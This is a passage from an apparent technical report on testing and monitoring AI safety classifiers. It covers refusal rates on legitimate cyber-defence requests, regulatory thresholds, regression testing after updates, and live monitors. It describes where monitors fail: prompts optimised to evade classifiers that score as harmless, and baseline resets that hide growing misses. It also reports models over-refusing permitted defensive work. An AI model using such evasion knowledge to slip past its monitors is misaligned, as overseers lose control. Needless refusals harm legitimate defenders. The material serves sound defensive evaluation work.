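A review team can handle only a limited number of flags a day. In the example, the middle threshold produces about 5,095 flags a day, including the correct ones. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 170 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days. The high threshold produces 580 flags, enough work for two or three people. If traffic doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, the acceptable flag rate falls by half. Review also prevents less harm if the user receives the answer before a reviewer reads it.

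### What refusals cost defenders

None of the eight cases includes a measurement of how much a false alarm harms the person who receives it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI models, gives some evidence of how often legitimate users are refused help. It examined 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291 of them (12.2%).

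| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (making a system's settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

These were refusals, including vague or deflecting answers, by three main models from 2024. They were not flags from a separate classifier, so they can't fill a gap in the table of cases. Refusal rates ranged from 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The spread between tasks shows how an average can look tolerable while people doing one kind of work have nearly half their requests refused.

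The researchers counted refusals with a program that searches for stock phrases. They call their rates upper bounds because, in a check of 200 answers, the program found refusals in 50% and people found them in 35%. I don't think the check supports this, because the 200 answers were probably not a random sample. The program counted about 12% of all answers as refusals, so a random 200 should have included only about 24 of those. The sample was probably half counted refusals and half other answers. If so, the published agreement rate implies that 35 of the 100 counted answers weren't refusals and that the program missed 5 refusals in the other 100. Because the program counted far fewer answers as refusals than not, these two errors nearly cancel across all 2,390 answers, and the corrected rate is still about 12%.

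Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 2.72 times as often as the rest. But the published percentages imply that only 118 requests contained such a word and that they account for 36 of the 291 refusals, so most refusals must have had another cause. Campbell and colleagues found that a request's overall meaning predicted refusals much better than the listed words did, so a developer who only removed a few trigger words would probably fix little.

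The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote the requests to leave the authorisation out, refusals fell to 13.7%. The refusal rate was 50% when a request had both a listed word and a claim of authorisation, but that figure seems to rest on ten requests. There is some reason to be wary of such claims, since attackers make them too. In a post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) argues that the system should receive authorisation as a separate signal instead of reading it in the prompt. That could lower the false-positive rate for verified defenders without loosening the threshold for everyone else.

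The study doesn't show how much the refusals hurt the teams, because the researchers describe a comparison between each team's refusal rate and its competition score but give no result. They expect refusals to hinder autonomous agents more than people, because an agent can't rephrase a refused request. But this depends on the design, and auto mode's agent usually tries again.

In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI accepts that no system can guarantee that it will prevent all cyber misuse without severely affecting defensive work. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome*, a framework partly funded by the UK's AI Security Institute, would at least make this trade-off explicit, so a provider can adjust its refusal policy and others can audit it. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) showed that attackers can also trigger false alarms deliberately.

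### Who sets the number

FIDO's limits are the only ones in the eight cases that come from a body that neither builds the detector nor runs the test. Official guidance for AI developers leaves them to set their own limits.

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The institute's example of a requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. The outline gives no catch rate or false-positive limit. Stating the requirement first is still valuable, because it makes it harder for developers to decide afterwards that whatever the classifier scored was good enough.

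A developer can't tell from a catch rate alone how much risk remains. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) builds on the five steps and describes an argument that safeguards keep risk below a specified level. It starts from the premise that researchers lack a systematic way to turn safeguard test results into risk estimates. With such a method, a developer could work back from an acceptable level of risk to the catch rate it requires, but someone would still have to decide what level is acceptable.

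The EU's voluntary code of practice gives developers of the most advanced general-purpose models one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires companies that sign to define measurable tiers of dangerous capability, but their safeguards only have to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The measures on safeguards and acceptable risk set no required rate. Companies must also add a safety margin in case someone gets around the safeguards, and must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their decisions depend on it.

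The chapter's preamble encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly reducing beneficial medical uses. This implies that false alarms do harm, but the preamble sets no limit on how many are acceptable.

There is a decent case for leaving the number out, because a 95% catch rate means less on an easy corpus than on a hard one, and developers might tune their classifiers to the official test. FIDO can enforce a percentage because it also prescribes the types of attack, the number of attempts and the laboratory's role. An AI regulator that copied only the percentage would achieve little. But if a rule uses a word like "sufficiently" instead, the company being judged decides what it means, at least until a regulator disagrees.

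Developers publish numbers for particular products, such as OpenAI's 95% for its topic classifier and Anthropic's limits on refusals, but their general safety policies can be much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these policies partly on whether they include proof that the safeguards are sufficient. One company scored 10% on that criterion because it acknowledged that proof was necessary but offered none, and it scored zero for outside verification.

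GovAI finds that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work. It proposes that developers report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with false-positive rates on harmless prompts. It also proposes a separate assessment for each major way a model is offered, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. GovAI doesn't propose a pass mark, but a regulator could use comparable figures from several companies to see what rates are achievable before setting one.

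## Re-testing after a change, and noticing a classifier that has become too lenient

A classifier's test score applies only to the version, settings and material that were tested. Almost any change to the system can make the score out of date, and so can a change in what users send.

### What makes an old score invalid

| Change | How it can alter the results |
|---|---|
| Threshold | items that score between the old and new thresholds get the opposite verdict |
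| Prompt or policy text | a guard model that reads its rules draws the line elsewhere, and some correct labels may change too |
| Retraining | the classifier learns from new examples and may lose some of its old catches |
| Underlying model | a classifier built on another model produces different scores when that model changes |
| Model being screened | the classifier receives answers in a different style, or different internal activity |
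| Surrounding software | the software may shorten the text, stop the classifier early or misread its verdict |
| Traffic | new users, languages and attacks arrive, although the classifier is the same |

A new threshold is the easiest change to check. If the operator saved each test item's score, it can apply the new threshold to those scores without running the classifier again.

Retraining can change any verdict, so saved scores don't help afterwards. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that compares versions of text classifiers on examples altered in ways that should not affect the verdict. In 81 comparisons covering three updates, it flagged 16 losses, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. A new version could do better overall and still fail more often on these examples.

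Software around the classifier can break it without touching it. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked OpenAI's o3 to rate how dangerous prompts were, with a limit on how many tokens it could produce. The model's hidden reasoning counts towards the limit, so a low limit left no room for the rating. At 80 tokens, only 13% of hostile prompts got a rating, while Leong's fitted curve implies that over 99% of simple harmless prompts would. An engineer who lowered the limit to save money and then tried a few ordinary requests would notice nothing. (The hostile prompts were also longer, so their harmfulness may not be the cause.)

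Leong's own test software had a similar fault. It cut every text to 1,000 characters, so the classifiers received only harmless text for 200 of the 300 long test prompts.

When a guard runs on a model that another company hosts, the host may update the model without telling the operator. Requesting a fixed version helps only while the host offers one. Other classifiers work on embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that such classifiers failed when the embeddings shifted by only about 1% to 2%, though the classifiers' confidence stayed high. The researchers created the shift artificially, but they expect real updates to be at least as damaging and recommend retraining the classifier with every new model version.

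*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes re-testing automatically whenever the model version, prompt templates, document search or document collection changes. Like FIDO's certification rules, this list depends on someone knowing that a change has happened. The operator gets no notice when traffic changes or a host makes a silent update, so it also needs to re-test at fixed intervals.

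### Comparing two versions on the same items

Before comparing the old and new classifiers, the operator freezes the test set, the labels and every setting it doesn't intend to change. *Alteron* stores the test set with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits an item. The operator then runs both classifiers on the same items. Reusing the old classifier's saved results is risky because the surrounding software may have changed since.

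Test totals must include timeouts and unreadable verdicts. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026), on regression tests for learned simulations, never counts an inconclusive or incomplete test as a pass. Changing one thing at a time also helps. Anthropic changed both the rules and the training data of Fable 5's biology classifier, so comparing only the versions before and after could not show which change caused a given drop in performance.

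Suppose an update raises the number of misses on 1,000 hostile items from 50 to 70:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version caught | 915 | 35 | 950 |
| Old version missed | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

The updated classifier missed 35 items that the old version had caught and caught 15 that it had missed. Researchers call the 35 new misses negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate as the number of negative flips divided by the number of items the old version got right, which here is 35/950, or 3.7%.

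McNemar's test checks whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than chance would explain. It uses only the 50 items whose verdict changed. If the versions were equally good, each of those items would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. With b losses and c gains,

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = 20² / 50 = 8.0,

which gives a p-value of about 0.005. Equally good versions would produce a split this uneven about one time in 200. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses a more cautious formula that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, and this gives about 0.007. The exact version of the test in *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which treats the changed items as coin tosses, gives about the same.

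If the two versions had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 items, the difference between miss rates of 5.0% and 7.0% would have a p-value of about 0.06, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. That calculation allows for one version getting harder items by chance, but both versions were tested on the same items. A paired comparison gives a rise in the miss rate of between about 0.6 and 3.4 percentage points.

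McNemar's test uses only the number of items that changed in each direction, so an update with 35 losses and 35 gains would look neutral even if the losses were requests for help with weapons and the gains were spam. The operator should compare losses and gains within each category, and do the same for harmless items that the new version starts or stops flagging.

Small categories provide little statistical evidence. A category with no gains must have at least six losses before the exact test gives a p-value below 5%. Testing ten unrelated categories at that threshold also carries up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Reading the 35 newly missed items is quicker and often more informative. A single missed item that gives real help with a weapon may be reason enough to hold back the release.

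A p-value above 5% also doesn't show that an update is safe, because the test may have been too small to detect a problem. An operator can instead decide in advance how large a loss in performance it will accept. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) did this for small probes that correct a guard model's likely mistakes. When simulated traffic changed, the probes were refitted, and the new version was accepted only if its catch rate was at most 5 points below the earlier standard and its false-positive rate at most 5 points above.

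The catch rate was measured on 300 held-out items, with a standard error of 3 to 7 points. If the error was 5 points, a version whose true catch rate had fallen by 10 points would pass about one time in six, and an unchanged version would fail as often. Checking the tolerance reliably would take a larger test. Sandoval and Topcu accepted a repair in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, but the repair raised the catch rate on held-out items in only 44 of them.

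### Measuring the noise first

Some verdicts change between runs even without an update. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed test items in one run and 8 in the next. The totals were nearly equal, but the model gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11 of the 18 items.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, compared coding agents under different harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. In the median case, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of the hardest tasks, and rerunning the same harness changed the same share. They also cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged setup differed by up to 6 points. Setting the model's randomness to zero did not remove the variation.

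An operator can measure this noise by running the old classifier twice before testing the new one. If the second run missed 12 items that the first caught and caught 12 that the first missed, roughly half of the 50 changes in the worked example would probably have happened without the update. When the noise is large, the operator can run each item several times on each version and compare the averages, as Liu and Han do when they have repeated runs.

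Random changes normally go in both directions, so they make a real loss harder to detect but don't usually create a false one. They can create a false loss when the operator used the old version's results to choose items for the corpus. For example, if the operator kept only attacks that the old version had caught, running that same version again could show losses but never gains.

### Keeping old attacks and adding new ones

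A frozen corpus becomes a worse measure of a classifier's catch rate over time, as developers fix the misses and attackers change methods. It is still worth keeping because it can show when an update has stopped the classifier from catching attacks it used to catch. An attack from two years ago may be easy to catch, but it still works if the classifier misses it. The *Risk-based test framework* recommends a compact frozen set that includes earlier failures, so that a repaired fault can't return unnoticed.

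The operator also needs a fresh held-out set to estimate how the classifier handles current attacks. Once developers have studied those items, the operator can move them to the frozen corpus and must replace them with new ones. The operator should then run the old version on the enlarged corpus too, since otherwise a lower score might only mean that the added items are harder.

Running both versions on the fresh set also helps explain a poor result. If the old version does just as badly, attackers have probably found methods that neither version handles, and undoing the update wouldn't help.

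### When fewer flags look like good news

A drop in flags can mean less misuse, fewer false alarms or more misses. Often, a classifier that has become more lenient barely changes the number of flags. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, the classifier raises 95 correct flags and about 5,000 false ones. If its catch rate fell from 95% to 50% and its false-positive rate stayed the same, the daily total would fall from about 5,095 to 5,050. Random variation alone would often change the total by more than that.

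Even a complete failure can last for months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging.

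Anthropic later ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people sent in that period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. According to The Next Web, staff read only flagged transcripts, so the review would have missed any misuse the model did not flag. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems elsewhere that it did not know about.

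Anthropic measured a 0.05% refusal rate for its latest Constitutional Classifiers. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 flags. Contractor traffic may be quite different, but anyone who tracked flags separately for each platform would have noticed a count of zero.

An older failure occurred in Facebook's News Feed, which ranks posts instead of blocking them. The feed is supposed to show harmful posts to fewer people, but from October 2021 to March 2022 it spread many of them further. Engadget's *Facebook News Feed bug injected misinformation into users' feeds for months* reports that the fault affected as much as half of all News Feed views. Futurism dates the fault to 2019, about two years before its effects became noticeable. According to TechHQ, a spokesman for Facebook's parent company, Meta, said the original report had "vastly overstated" the bug.

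Fact-checkers had flagged some of the posts that the News Feed promoted, so testing the labels alone would not have found the fault. A test also has to confirm that a flag leads to the intended action. Staff saw the effect in October, but the problem took six months to fix, according to *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022).

### Four checks on a live classifier

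| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Known harmful items sent through the live system | a classifier that is off, broken or weaker against known attacks | new attacks, and any route that the items don't take |
| Alarm on a falling flag rate | a shutdown, or a threshold that someone raised too far | lost catches when most flags are false alarms |
| Random review of unflagged items | a common kind of harm that nobody had thought to test | rare harm |
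| A second detector | attacks that get past only the first one | attacks that get past both |

Inserted items give the most direct evidence because the operator knows the right answer for each one. Suppose the operator inserts 100 a day from a large pool, the classifier normally catches 95% of that pool, and an alarm sounds at 11 or more misses in a day. A false alarm would occur about once every three months. If the catch rate fell to 80%, the alarm would almost certainly sound on the first day. If it fell only to 90%, the alarm would sound on about two days in five.

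The test items have to take the same route as real requests, through every product and platform. Items sent only through Claude's public chat service would not have revealed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms. The operator also has to mark the items in its records so that it can discard any harmful answers and exclude the items from its misuse statistics.

Flag-rate alarms require almost no resources, and they work better when the operator counts flags separately for each platform, language and category of harm. In the example of a million requests, losing half the catches barely changes the total number of flags. But if 95 correct flags and 20 false ones were all in one category, the same loss would cut that category's flags from 115 to about 70. The operator should also count requests that get no verdict, since a classifier that times out raises no flags.

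To test second detectors, Leong used an automated attack to alter 100 harmful prompts, 49 of which then scored below the threshold of DeBERTa, a small classifier. A disagreement alarm using Llama Guard 3 caught 37 of the 49, one using another small classifier caught 46, and the two together caught 48. However, an attack optimised against two related classifiers at once got past both on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged.

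GPT-4o mini, a cheap general-purpose model, flagged 41 of the same 49 prompts and 7 of 1,000 harmless ones. At a million requests a day, that false-positive rate would produce about 7,000 false alarms daily, so people could review only a sample of the disagreements. The model flagged only 31 of the 49 attacks in Spanish. A second detector would add little in languages where the first is also weak.

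### Watching the scores for a shift

Instead of counting flags, a monitor can watch all of a classifier's scores. Leong's main monitor keeps the latest 100 or 200 scores and compares them with the same number from an earlier, normal period. It calculates

D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_normal(x)| over all scores x,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. If 95% of normal scores are at or below 0.3 but only 60% of recent ones are, D is at least 0.35. The monitor sounds an alarm when D exceeds a limit based on harmless traffic. None of this requires labels.

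Leong tested the monitor on streams of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 different ones, mostly harmful. With real jailbreak prompts, it detected the change in 17 of 20 runs (85%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 95%), after an average delay of 32.6 prompts. The 20 runs involved only two classifiers and reused the same prompts, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The main experiment covered four classifiers and five kinds of change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in all 800 runs, and 694 counted as successes. The other 106 failed because the monitor raised an alarm before the change or on a matching stream where nothing had changed.

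These streams changed abruptly from harmless to mostly harmful prompts, which seldom happens on a real service. In a simulation with a constant mix, the monitor detected the shift at least 80% of the time only when about 20% of the traffic changed. A method that adds up small deviations reached the same detection rate when 4% changed, after about 930 prompts. If harmful requests normally make up 0.01% of traffic, even a tenfold increase would be far too small for either method to detect.

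More seriously, a score monitor can't detect an attack that receives a normal score. When Leong streamed 22 prompts that had been altered to get past DeBERTa, the monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Most of the prompts scored about 0.01, like harmless ones. The small number of prompts may explain part of this failure, because even though Llama Guard scored most of them as dangerous, the monitor on its scores detected the change in only 14 of 40 runs.

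Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also causes false alarms. When Leong added material such as creative writing and computer code, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the limit again on a representative sample brought it down to 2.6%.

Sandoval and Topcu monitor a guard's internal activity for signs that its verdict is wrong, treating "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts separately. This can reveal some misses that don't change the flag rate. They gradually added a kind of harmful material that the monitor hadn't been trained on, and it raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up 11.5% of traffic. A score monitor like Leong's also raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically at 13.4%. On 90 clean streams, the score monitor raised no false alarms, whereas the internal monitor raised 14.

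After each repair, Sandoval and Topcu treated the new mix of traffic as normal. When they introduced several kinds of harm one after another, two of the later ones, material harm and fraud, set off no alarm. Without an alarm, nobody labelled any items, so nobody could tell whether the guard was handling those harms correctly. An operator who regularly resets what counts as normal can therefore fail to notice that a classifier is missing more and more harmful content.

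### How much to re-test, and how often

Running the full frozen corpus can be cheap for text classifiers. Leong's calls to GPT-4o mini cost about $0.033 per thousand, so running 10,000 items through two versions would cost about $0.66. Long inputs and reasoning models cost more, and testing an agent's actions may require a working copy of its environment for each item.

People's time is the larger expense, because someone has to write fresh attacks, label them and read the changed verdicts. Sandoval and Topcu's simulated repairs used a median of 600 new labels each. That much labeling is hard to repeat for every update, and Liu and Han note that popular harnesses for coding agents have more than two releases a day.

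After a minor software change, the operator can run a partial test of a few hundred items that cover every category, past failures and scores near the threshold, and check that every item gets a readable verdict. The best argument for such a test is that it should reveal within minutes a classifier that is switched off or badly broken. Verdicts on items near the threshold are the most likely to change after a small adjustment, but retraining can also change verdicts on items that used to score far from it.

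Testing on only part of the corpus makes modest losses much harder to find. In the worked example, a random tenth of the corpus would contain only three or four newly missed items and one or two newly caught ones, too few to be real evidence of a decline. Liu and Han found that 45 tasks would reveal a difference of a dozen points only about half the time, while 445 tasks would reveal a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

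It therefore makes sense to run the quick test after every change, and the whole frozen corpus whenever the classifier, its rules, its underlying model or the model it screens changes. Testers can also try new attacks on a schedule and before major releases, preferably attacks from outsiders who withhold some of them, as Apollo Research did with auto mode.

The operator should compare each release with both the previous one and the last version that passed the full test. If every update lowered the catch rate by half a percentage point, the drop from one release to the next might not look alarming, but after ten updates the catch rate would have fallen by five points.
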